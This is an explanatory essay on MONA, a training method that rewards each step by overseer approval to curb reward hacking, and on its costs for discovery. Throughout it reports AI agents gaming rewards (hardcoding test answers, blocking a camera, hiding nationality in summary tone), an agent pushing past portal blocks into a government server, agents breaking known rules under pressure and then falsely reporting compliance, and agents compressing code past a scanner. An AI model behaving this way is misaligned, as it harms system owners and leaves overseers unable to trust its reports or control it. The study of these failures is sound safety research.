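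The team repeated the comparison with neural networks, which learn from experience instead of calculating the best move for every position. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the team's released data. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, it hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. A network that blocked the camera every time at the start of MONA training also unlearned the hack, so the method can remove a learned hack as well as steer agents away from discovering it.

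These figures come from training with a flawless overseer. Heath replaced it with two small models that learned from recorded games to estimate how likely a move was to be part of intended play or a hack. The best agent trained on their estimates never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence for MONA with a learned overseer.

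### What the theorem leaves open

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, an agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. This happened entirely in the second step, so cutting the link between the steps could not prevent it. The penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect and fix, because an agent can do less in one step than in many, and can't first move into a situation that humans have never seen. They describe this as a pragmatic argument, not a proof.

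An agent may also have goals other than the MONA reward. It might have acquired them before MONA training, or learned during training to pursue something that coincided with the reward. Such an agent could work out that a particular action now would commit its later selves to a plan it likes. MONA would not reward it for this, but the theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so it does not rule out an agent acting on other motives. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues write that "there are no guarantees".

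Even an agent with no such goals could carry out a multi-step hack by luck, if each step happens to look best on its own. A small example in the paper shows that a short horizon can be an unreliable measure of an agent's reach. As Lindner roughly recalled it to Filan, one path gives rewards of +1, then −10, then +100, and the other gives −1, then +10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the better path, because +1 beats −1, and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the worse path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the better path again.

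Looking further ahead can therefore lead to a lower total, and a short-sighted agent can reach a distant reward by accident. If that reward came from a hack, the agent would have found the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents unlikely in practice and much less dangerous than a search for hacks. Lindner said the team had looked for assumptions that would rule out these accidents but found none it was happy with.

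### Ngo's objection

An overseer who forecasts the consequences of an action has to imagine them, and may be fooled by what they imagine. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this objection in 2020, and Filan put it to Lindner with Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The imagined propaganda may persuade the overseer, or the overseer may not recognise it and see only that the book will sell. Either way, the overseer approves the first paragraph, and training rewards the AI for the first step of a long manipulation.

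Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but replied that training is unlikely to find it. Training improves an agent through small changes, each of which has to receive more approval than the alternatives. He said the objection seems to assume an agent that already makes long-term plans against its overseer.

Filan then described a case that needs no such agent. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is mildly intoxicating. The overseer imagines using it, foresees feeling good and giving it a high rating, and therefore approves it now. Small changes that make the chemical more intoxicating then earn more approval, without anyone planning it. Lindner had no argument against this story. He thought the later reward was influencing the approval, which designers have to prevent, and said the team had no general method for doing so.

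They agreed that overseers would be vulnerable if they correctly predicted that an action would lead to a high reward later but didn't realise that the reward came from a trick. Overseers who don't foresee the reward give the action no extra approval, and those who see both the reward and the trick will disapprove. Lindner thought people would rarely predict the reward and miss the trick, but agreed that a prediction market could produce this combination. In such a market, traders bet on the final reward, and some may spot a trick and bet on its success without telling anyone how it works.

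This combination seems less unusual in research. If the mathematician rates the agent's steps by asking "Will this lead to a good timing result on Friday?", they may learn from experience that good results tend to follow changes to the timing code. They could then approve such changes without knowing why the results improve. The mathematician is safer asking whether they can see how the step would help multiply matrices.

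### When MONA is worth its cost

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. It also gives up good strategies that overseers can't recognise in advance, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Somebody also has to supply the approval, which Lindner expects to cost more than MONA saves in computing. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when the measure of the outcome is imperfect and people don't trust their ability to judge the safety and quality of the steps.

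In 2025 they advised developers to start with better monitoring rather than MONA, since people could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward. METR's example from that year fits this advice, because people caught the model interfering with its own timing.

But using a monitor's verdicts as a training reward carries a risk. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that has to make money online and discovers that it can send out ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the code. If developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thought that was useful. The researchers compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant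 bacteria alive. Developers who can't tolerate even a few hidden failures may therefore need MONA earlier.

MONA would change little about how chatbots are trained. Lindner pointed out that the usual training on human ratings is already close to MONA, because people typically rate one response at a time. The change would be larger for a research agent that works for a day. Trainers might let it work for an hour and then rate whether its approach is good, instead of rewarding it for the final result.

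In the matrix example, a symbolic check of the seven products makes a false result very unlikely, so MONA would add little evidence that the method is correct. Measuring the method's speed is a much weaker test, especially if the agent can edit the timing code. A laboratory could reserve MONA for agents with that kind of access, or remove the access.

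## Whether approving each step would block discoveries

If an agent earns approval only for steps that an overseer finds promising, it may never learn to take the surprising ones. That could be a serious cost in research, because people have often already tried the steps whose point is easy to see. The worry can be put as a short argument:

1. Some discoveries require steps whose value no overseer can foresee.
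2. Step approval rewards a step only if the overseer foresees its value.
3. An agent trained on step approval will therefore not learn to make those discoveries.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. Under MONA, most research steps earn only the overseer's forecast of their usefulness.

This conclusion needs qualifying, because approval does not penalize a step for being obscure. Suppose a discovery takes three obscure steps, and at each one the agent has 20 options that look equally good to the overseer, only one of them right. An agent that picks at random will get all three right about once in 8,000 attempts. A laboratory could run 8,000 attempts and use a result check to find the success. But the successful attempt would earn no more approval than the others, so training on approval would not improve the odds for the next 8,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make the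 agent more likely to repeat the successful choices. And if the overseer slightly prefers one of the wrong options, training on approval will steer the agent away from the right one.

So the argument depends mostly on the first premise. "No overseer" is a strong condition, since an overseer can be a team of experts with AI assistants, and the agent can explain what it proposes to do.

### Byrnes's three reasons to expect a high cost

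Byrnes thinks overseers will miss a lot. He accepts that approving each step stops training from rewarding hidden multi-step plans, but he doubts that a very capable AI trained this way could get anything significant done.

One reason is that the overseer lacks the project's context. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aircraft and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature its factory tempers the steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from many other sensible-sounding emails without learning a great deal about the aircraft and metallurgy. In the extreme case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project. The AI won't make up for the auditor's ignorance, because its training rewards it for how the email looks rather than for whether the aircraft flies.

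How much this matters depends partly on how many steps people audit. If they audit one step in a thousand and spend a hundred times as long on it as the agent did, auditing adds only 10% to the total work and leaves time for a lot of background reading. But the background reading grows as the project goes on, so late in a year-long project, even a hundred times as long may not be enough.

Byrnes's next reason is that an auditor may not be able to tell whether a step would give the AI information it lacks. In the example, an AI working on cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses. It proposes buying the American safety standard for lasers for $225. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure about this, but the auditor and the AI may each know things the other doesn't. The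 AI may already know the answer and propose the purchase only because such proposals get good ratings. Training then favours requests that look informative to the auditor over those that fill the AI's own gaps. Wasting $225 hardly matters, but experiments are also a way to get information, and a laboratory can't afford many that give the agent nothing new.

Finally, people may not understand an AI's good reason for an action. Careful audits with AI assistance would reduce this problem, but Byrnes doubts they would eliminate it.

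He was less certain than this list may suggest. He had in mind future systems that learn somewhat as a human brain does, and said his conclusions might not apply to language models. He thought that approving each step might not hurt the performance of the AI systems of the time, and might even improve it. He also worried that his objections had good answers he hadn't found.

### Move 37

Byrnes's example of a good action with obscure reasons is a famous move by Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. It was the 37th move in the second game of AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players. Farquhar and colleagues write that the move looked like a blunder at first and that experts recognised how good it was only after the game. They concede that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

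Farquhar and colleagues don't consider this a decisive objection. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a winning strategy is good even if nobody understands it. When the scoring rule may be flawed, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. In their blog post, they call giving up both discoveries and hacks "likely a worthwhile trade" for sufficiently superhuman systems. The trade looks worse in formal mathematics because, as with a win in Go, a proof can be checked without being understood, and Lean does this just as reliably when the proof baffles everyone.

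Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks move 37 is a poor example of a move that people could not have approved. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it. The video shows him returning and thinking hard, not treating the move as a mistake he could exploit. The commentators called it unusual but seemed to see some sense in it. Today's stronger Go programs also rate it as correct, which is not true of all AlphaGo's strange moves.

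So although human players would not have chosen move 37, they could recognise that it might be good. But approval training also requires the overseer to rate it above the ordinary good moves, and Filan himself says the commentators did not see why it should be the best. He thinks a top professional in 2016 might have rated it highly, but a good amateur would not have.

He finds better examples in the openings that Go programs have introduced. A person rejects an opening move because the opponent seems to have a strong reply, but the program has an answer to that reply that the person had not considered. After two or three such exchanges, the first move turns out to have been fine. Often a person can see this by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts around 200. No overseer would see the value of these moves at a glance, but a patient one could find it.

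#### Filan's proposed experiment

Filan suggested measuring how much approval limits performance by training a program like AlphaGo with MONA. The overseer would be a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, who is very good but much weaker than a professional. It would rate each move by estimating the chance of winning from the resulting position. The experiment would show how far the agent can surpass its overseer. Lindner, one of MONA's lead authors, called it a great proposal and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo now exist. Filan thought a graduate student could do it, perhaps with computing time from volunteers.

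Let V(s) be the overseer's chance of winning if they play the rest of the game from position s. Farquhar and colleagues' proof about expert forecasts implies that a perfectly trained agent will play at least as well as the overseer. It may play much better, because it always chooses the move that leads to the highest V.

But V also depends on how well the overseer would follow up. Suppose a professional would win 70% of the time after a brilliant move and 60% after a solid one. An amateur who doesn't know how to continue might win 35% of the time after the brilliant move and 45% after the solid one. With the amateur as overseer, the agent learns to play the solid move, even if it could have followed up the brilliant one itself. Farquhar and colleagues describe this kind of approval as one of the safest but also most restrictive. They expect that overseers will often do better to estimate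 how useful an action would be if the agent carried on, without watching what it does next. In Go, the amateur would estimate how promising a move is if a stronger player continues the game.

A good result in Go would not address Byrnes's other two arguments. Both players can see the whole board, so the overseer has no project history to catch up on. The agent also has no standards to buy.

### Judging ideas and inventing them

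Lindner is optimistic because he finds research proposals much easier to judge than to invent. When he advises students, he often thinks an idea is great and worth pursuing, even though he would not have come up with it himself. He argues that this kind of feedback could produce an agent that is much better at research than he is, and that feedback from better researchers could improve it further.

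The MONA experiments offer some support. A reader of the blog post asked whether the agent could do better than an overseer that chose the actions itself. One of the researchers replied that the agent's true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks, even though its overseer was a similar model. This is not a clean test, because the researchers had told the agent in the programming task to program badly, so it started out weaker than its overseer. Some of the reward also came from tests and correct loan decisions rather than from the overseer's opinion.

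Another comment under the post by Farquhar and colleagues sorts tasks by how hard it is to judge ideas compared with inventing them. If a good idea is obvious once someone has had it, MONA may work as well as the best ordinary training. If judging ideas is hard but easier than inventing them, MONA's agent may learn to flatter the overseer. If judging ideas is harder than inventing them, the overseer gains nothing from the agent's suggestions.

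Overseers may also reject good steps deliberately. Another comment recommends that raters mark down a leap they can't follow, even a correct one, and prefer a longer series of steps that each make sense and reach the same conclusion. This doesn't have to block a discovery if such a series exists. Mathematicians routinely fill in leaps this way when a colleague asks. The first premise then applies only to discoveries that nobody can reach by steps an overseer could follow.

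### How well experts judge proposals in advance

Lindner's experience with students is one person's impression, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how consistently researchers judge proposals that nobody has carried out yet. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 safety research proposals, written by Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

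Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their own pair about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% for judgements the researcher felt strongly confident about, but stayed around chance for the rest. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread the proposal.

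For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with these judgements 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

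Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. On the other 18 pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. An AI overseer with this bias would train an agent to stick closely to its brief, which is a poor way to encourage unexpected discoveries.

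More careful overseers could probably improve on these figures. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, whereas MONA's designers would let an overseer spend thousands of hours on an important step. The models could not discuss their judgements. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one author accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

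However, the test measures whether researchers agree, not whether the proposals succeeded. If every pair of proposals had a right answer and two researchers each found it 87% of the time, independently, they would agree 77% of the time. But they could also agree that often because they share the same prejudices. Asking more experts averages out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share, and experts have shared a mistake when a discovery surprises their whole field.

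*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with 2026 papers from the same fields. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The paper takes this as a sign that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked. That is probably right for most of them, but reviewers would also have given a bad rating to an overlooked opportunity if they failed to recognise it. Somebody would have to carry out some of the low-rated proposals to find out whether any were good.

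Experts can also disagree when the proposals are all fairly good. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared a trained model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, one pair at a time. All three agreed on only 5–12% of pairs. Three people choosing at random between the first proposal, the second and a tie would agree 11% of the time. Overall, the model won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10, so the two sets of proposals may have differed little.

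Replacing human overseers with AI also raises the problem of how strict to make them. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested the older open model Llama 3.3 70B against expert judgements of research proposals. With a standard prompt, the model passed every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. If a project needed five approvals from an overseer this strict, and the overseer's mistakes were independent, a project with only sound steps would have a 23% chance of getting through.

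### Larger steps and approved searches

Overseers can avoid many of these judgements by approving larger pieces of work. Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, recommends in the comments that a computer-using agent take perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks, in each step. Lindner would make each step as long as possible without letting the agent cause a catastrophe within it or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. An agent can then find unforeseen strategies within a step, as long as the overseer can judge the result.

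This helps with the laser standard. If the agent buys the document, reads it and designs the laser in one step, the overseer rates the finished design. The agent then gains from buying the documents it needs, and the overseer doesn't have to guess what the agent already knows.

A discovery that requires only thought or computation may fit into one step. An agent could work out all seven of Strassen's products privately, then submit them in one proposal with the algebra that shows they give the right answer. The overseer can easily approve this without having to foresee anything, because the proposal already contains a result that anyone can check.

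An overseer can also approve a search without approving each candidate. The FunSearch researchers only had to judge that their search was worth running, which is much easier than predicting which of a million programs would be best. They could have approved it even if they expected it to fail, because of the possible gain.

Filan pointed out a danger in approving anything that searches on the agent's behalf. If the agent proposes handing a task to another program or setting up a company, the overseer may correctly predict that the program or company will achieve its stated goal but have no idea how. Banning such proposals is difficult because many things search for ways to reach a goal, and even asking a friend for help can count. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves on this basis is rewarding the expected outcome in advance, which MONA's designers want to avoid. Large steps and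 approved searches therefore recover many discoveries by letting results determine what happens inside the step, where MONA doesn't protect against reward hacking.

### Which discoveries are at risk

The argument that approving each step would block discoveries fails for most proofs, algorithms and mathematical constructions. An agent can find them by private reasoning or by a search that people have approved, and deliver them with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's foresight. The argument would still apply if overseers insisted on rating each line of a proof separately, but they have little reason to do that when a program can check the whole proof.

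It is stronger for research in which the agent must act on the world many times and choose each action based on the last one's result. An agent that has run a chemistry project for months might want to repeat a failed reaction at an unusual temperature because of a faint pattern in its measurements. If it can show the pattern to a chemist, a good overseer may approve. If the reaction is cheap and safe, the overseer can approve a batch of such experiments without expecting any particular one to work, much as Peltz tested drugs he had not picked himself.

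That leaves experiments that are expensive or risky and whose purpose the agent cannot explain convincingly. Some important discoveries may depend on them, but approval training would give an agent no reason to propose them. An overseer also has good reason to refuse them, because the overseer cannot tell a brilliant hunch from a mistake or the first step of a hack. A laboratory could let people veto only the dangerous experiments and train the agent on how the others turn out. The agent could then learn from hunches that nobody else shared, but the laboratory would lose the myopic guarantee.

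## What is lost when the result sets the reward

A laboratory that trains an agent on experimental results gives up the myopic guarantee. How much it loses depends on what the agent can affect between an early step and the final check.

### When a later score reaches an earlier step

The proof of the guarantee works because nothing that happens after Monday feeds into the reward for Monday's action. Suppose the laboratory in the matrix example adds Friday's test score, c, to that reward. The causal diagram then contains the path

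aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sₙ → c,

where aᵢ is Monday's action and sᵢ to sₙ are the states of the project from Monday to Friday. Since c is now part of what the agent maximises, the agent can have an incentive to control c and every state on the path. Those states include the clock, the test pairs, the computing budget and the mathematician's trust in the agent. Making c a small part of the reward weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

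The diagram cannot distinguish welcome influence, such as writing a good search program, from unwelcome influence, such as altering the clock.

The AI is rewarded only for effects that occur by the time of the check. If the laboratory tests the program on Wednesday and counts nothing after that, an action on Monday earns no reward for its effects on Thursday. Frequent checks of intermediate results therefore give the AI less opportunity for a hack that takes a long time, if the project has intermediate results worth checking.

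A result check also leaves the guarantee intact if it rewards only the step that delivers the result. In the MONA programming task, both training methods rewarded the agent for its program's test score, but only ordinary training also credited that score to the earlier step of writing the tests. A laboratory can also leave the check out of training and use it only to decide what to publish. But if it trains twenty agents on approval and keeps the one with the best test scores, an agent that hacks the tests by chance could still be selected, although this creates much less pressure to hack than training on the scores does.

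Restoring an incentive does not mean the agent will act on it. Farquhar and colleagues built another task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. An agent that won earned the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in half the auctions, so both could have earned more by taking turns and winning for a penny. Under ordinary training, the agents tried ways to coordinate, such as signalling a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001 and a low one with 0.01. But they settled on bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers think the complicated training set-up probably caused this, and they left the task out of their main results.

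### Letting a frozen model finish the task

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a compromise between forecasts and results, which they call grounded approval, on the loan task. Ordinary training on that task had taught agents to hide the applicant's nationality in their summaries.

In the compromise, a separate copy of Gemini read the agent's summary and made the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The researchers never trained this copy, and they still trained the agent on one step at a time. The set-up looks promising because the approval reflects a result instead of an opinion. It also prevents the agent from developing a code with its later self, because the model making the decision never changes.

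The agent quickly learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries anyway, and switching the nationalities on the applications changed the decisions again. This did not happen when the approval came from a language model that only gave its opinion of the summary.

Only the agent had to learn for the hack to work, because Gemini already responded to tone and the agent just had to discover this. A fixed testing script in the matrix example also responds in predictable ways, and an agent rewarded according to the script's verdict can learn them.

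Another measurement in the paper helps explain the result. MONA agents trained without grounded approval wrote neutral summaries, and the frozen copy earned only about half as much reward from them as the agents did. Deciding well from a neutral summary evidently took some learning. Grounded approval rewards any summary that leads the frozen copy to the correct decision, so it favours summaries that already indicate the decision.

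### Six ways to construct approval

Grounded approval is one of several ways to produce the approval that MONA needs. Farquhar and colleagues list six, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the matrix example, the mathematician could rate Monday's proposal as follows:

1. Imagine finishing the project personally, and approve the proposal if it would help.
2. Estimate how useful the proposal would be if the agent carried on, without watching what the agent does next.
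3. Ask a better forecaster for one of these estimates, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. Finish the project personally, in an accurate simulation or for real, and base the approval on the result.
5. Let the agent finish the project in a simulation, and base the approval on that result.
6. Let the agent finish the project for real, and pass the final reward back to Monday as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

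The mathematician predicts the result in the first three and observes a result in the others. Farquhar and colleagues used the second kind of approval in their main experiments. In general, they expect approval that depends more on outcomes to produce higher measured rewards but less safety.

Under the third method, results can again influence the reward if the forecasters bet on a trick without explaining it, as traders in a prediction market might.

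In the fourth method, the agent gains nothing from a hack that the mathematician would almost certainly never complete. But it does gain by nudging the mathematician towards a hack they might complete unknowingly. Farquhar and colleagues regard grounded approval as an example of this, with frozen Gemini as the overseer.

If the simulation is perfect, the fifth method gives the agent the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the agent at least gets no reward for exploiting parts of the world that the simulation leaves out.

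A result check can appear in several of these methods. If the mathematician only predicts whether the finished program will pass the test, the check belongs to the second method. If the laboratory copies its computers, lets the agent finish the project inside the copy and tests the program there, it is using the fifth. If it tests the real program and credits every earlier step, it is using the sixth. Checking the result may therefore remove the whole myopic guarantee or none of it, depending on which steps receive the score.

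The Lean kernel accepts the same proofs inside a copied computer as outside it, so the laboratory loses no accuracy by running the search in the copy. For a Lean proof, the fifth and sixth methods therefore differ only in what the agent could have affected besides the proof.

### What it costs to avoid outcomes

Forecasts keep the guarantee, but the agent may learn too little from them. Heath set out to measure how different kinds of approval perform in the camera game, in which an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. Heath's program can supply forecasts that are perfect, noisy, or systematically in error, or forecasts from models that have learned to judge moves. It can also adjust the learned models' estimates to better match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

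The learned approval for a move is the estimated probability that it belongs to intended play minus the estimated probability that it belongs to a hack. For example, a move with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 has an approval of 0.5. The approval is still a forecast, because the models rate the move without using the outcome of the current game.

None of the runs with learned approval returned to frequent hacking. The best of them, which used adjusted estimates and looked one step ahead, behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. In the other 88% or so, it neither did the task nor hacked. Its average score by the designers' standard was −0.363, not much better than the −0.5 an agent gets by wandering around for all 50 moves without pushing in a box.

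Taken at face value, the results show that replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one reduced intended behaviour by 88 percentage points. But the training was very short, most of the results come from single runs, and Heath asks whether the approval was too weak to teach the agent anything. Training for a million steps could help answer that by showing whether the agent learns the task, starts hacking or keeps failing. Heath also left the fourth and fifth methods for later work, so the experiment does not show how quickly safety declines as approval depends more on outcomes.

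An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that poor forecasts can make an agent less safe as well as less useful. When they removed approval from the camera game, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. A laboratory with unreliable overseers may therefore do better to shorten the agent's horizon and accept a weaker agent than to add approval that is mostly noise.

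### How much weight the check can carry

A laboratory might try to get the best of both by rewarding each step with its approval plus a share of the final score. Let the reward for Monday's action be

A + w × C,

where A is the mathematician's approval, C is 1 if the finished program passes Friday's check and 0 if it fails, and w is the weight on the check. Suppose the agent can set up the project in two ways. An honest set-up earns an approval of 0.8 and leads to a pass 30% of the time. A skewed set-up, which includes an odd change to the timing code, earns 0.5 and leads to a pass 95% of the time. The average rewards are:

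| Weight on the check | Honest set-up | Skewed set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.45 |

Training pushes toward the skewed set-up once w exceeds about 0.46, which is the difference in approval (0.3) divided by the difference in pass rates (0.65).

A weight of 0.25 looks safe here only because the mathematician already disliked the change to the timing code. If the change looked almost innocent and earned 0.79, the threshold would fall to about 0.015. If the mathematician saw no difference, any weight above zero would favour the skewed set-up. The better a trick is hidden, the lower the threshold, so no single weight is safe against all tricks.

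In practice, the weight on results can be large. In the MONA programming task, the score for the finished program counted ten times as much as the score for the tests, so w was 10. Under ordinary training, an agent could therefore increase its total reward by writing tests that scored 0.3 lower if that raised its program's score by more than 0.03.

Whether a better check would solve the problem depends on why the skewed set-up passes so often. Suppose both set-ups produce a faster program 30% of the time, but the altered clock makes the check accept about 93% of the skewed set-up's failures. If the laboratory measures the time on a separate machine that the agent cannot touch, both set-ups pass 30% of the time, and the honest one stays ahead by 0.3 whatever the weight. The check still has to be accurate, since an agent can also submit a bad program that an unaltered script wrongly accepts.

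Suppose the skewed set-up really produces a faster program 95% of the time, because the agent uses a stolen password to run its search on a university's computers. The program is correct and the clock is accurate, so moving the clock to another machine changes nothing, and training still favors the theft once w exceeds 0.46.

Rewarding the result can thus give an agent an incentive to influence the check, to reach a correct result by a harmful route, or both. Protecting the check from the agent deals with the first problem. Even a perfect checker would not prevent the second, because the program does work. Under MONA, the reward for stealing the password would depend only on the overseer's judgment of that step, not on the program it led to.

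### Correct results by harmful routes

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking for a statistic. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the company's usual safeguards. For one task, the model was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

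In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that on June 18 the agent encountered repeated blocks at the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way around them. According to OpenAI, the agent then ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the service. The company found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records.

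Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But OpenAI did not discover the breach until mid-August, and did not notify the government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. OpenAI's review also found that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in the state of Victoria, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at a national health institute.

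A checker that compared the agent's figure with the true one would have accepted a correct answer whether the agent found it in a published table or took it from the server. This doesn't prove that a reward for correct answers caused the breach, since agents may push past a refusal for other reasons. But the case shows that a harmless question with a checkable answer can lead to a break-in.

Only some forms of step approval would have helped. An overseer who saw a proposal to get around the portal's blocks would probably have rated it badly. But if the trainers had treated the whole research question as one step and rewarded the final figure, MONA would have reinforced the break-in too. And a bad rating after a break-in only makes the agent less likely to repeat it. To prevent the first one, somebody has to veto the action or make it impossible.

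#### Agents that read the rule and break it

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents break rules to finish ordinary office work. They built seven fictional organisations, with staff directories, internal documents and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could not fully complete its task without breaking a rule. In one, the agent's task was to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The best permitted outcome was to do part of the work, stop and report back.

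Researchers ran 12 open models with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to see the task through, plus up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. When a rule was in an internal document, the pressure raised the average rate of violations from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.5%.

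Ignorance of the rules explains few of these violations. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure that broke a rule written in a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In the grant scenario, one model noted that an exceptional payment method was meant for payments returned by a bank, and then used it anyway. The most common way to break a rule was to use an exceptional procedure like this after the tools had blocked the normal one, much as the Medicare agent looked for a way around its blocks.

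Lee and colleagues also wrote a program that checked whether each goal had been fully met. The check was accurate, but it would make a bad reward, because a trainer who rewarded only fully completed tasks would reward the agent only when it broke the rule. The researchers did not train any models this way, so their figures measure the effect of instructions to persist, not the effect of such a reward. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke rules found in documents in 1.0% of its runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so the behaviour is not inevitable.

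*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for the same pattern in agents that are given a performance target instead of a task to finish. It looks for cases where an agent understands a constraint but breaks it to improve its performance, although nobody asked it to do anything malicious.

#### Why penalties are not enough

The obvious remedy is to subtract points when an agent causes harm. In the stolen-password example with a weight of 1, the theft scores 0.35 points more on average than the honest set-up. If the laboratory catches one theft in ten, the penalty must exceed 3.5 points for the honest set-up to score higher on average. If the agent learned to halve its chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 7. Because the agent loses points only when it is caught, training on the penalty also rewards hiding the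 theft.

The laboratory cannot rely on the agent to report its own violations. Lee and colleagues had a language model read the final reports from a sample of runs in which agents broke a rule only under pressure. In 12 of 20 cases, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19. The researchers instead counted violations from the tools' own logs, which is much more reliable, but they could do this because they had decided in advance what the agent must leave alone in every scenario. A laboratory that sends an agent onto the internet cannot list everything there that the agent must not touch.

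OpenAI responded to the breach without relying on such a list. 24tv.ua's *ИИ-агент OpenAI за собственным решением взломал правительственные базы данных Австралии* reports that the company paused training with tools for its most powerful models and replaced their direct web access with stored copies of pages. An agent that can read only stored pages cannot break into the server they came from, though it may still give a wrong answer.

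## How a check can be passed without the discovery

Keeping an agent off the live internet does not stop it from submitting something that passes the check without being the discovery people wanted. This can happen in four ways:

- The specification means something other than what people had in mind.
- The checker has a bug and accepts a result that does not meet the specification.
- The test covers only some of the cases that matter.
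- The result is correct, but it is harmful or nobody understands it.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

A specification can fail to capture the intended question even when an expert wrote it and thousands of others have read it. In the Navier–Stokes problem, mathematicians want to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement of the problem in 2000 for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize. It lists four results, labelled A to D, any of which would settle the problem. A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, while C or D would show that it can stop being smooth.

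OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents proved C and D. In their solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner as its speed increases without limit.

The external force is the controversial part. Fefferman's statement C allows one, but most experts had been thinking about a fluid that blows up without one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who accepts that OpenAI settled the prize problem but says "the most important problem is unsolved". Later in September, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

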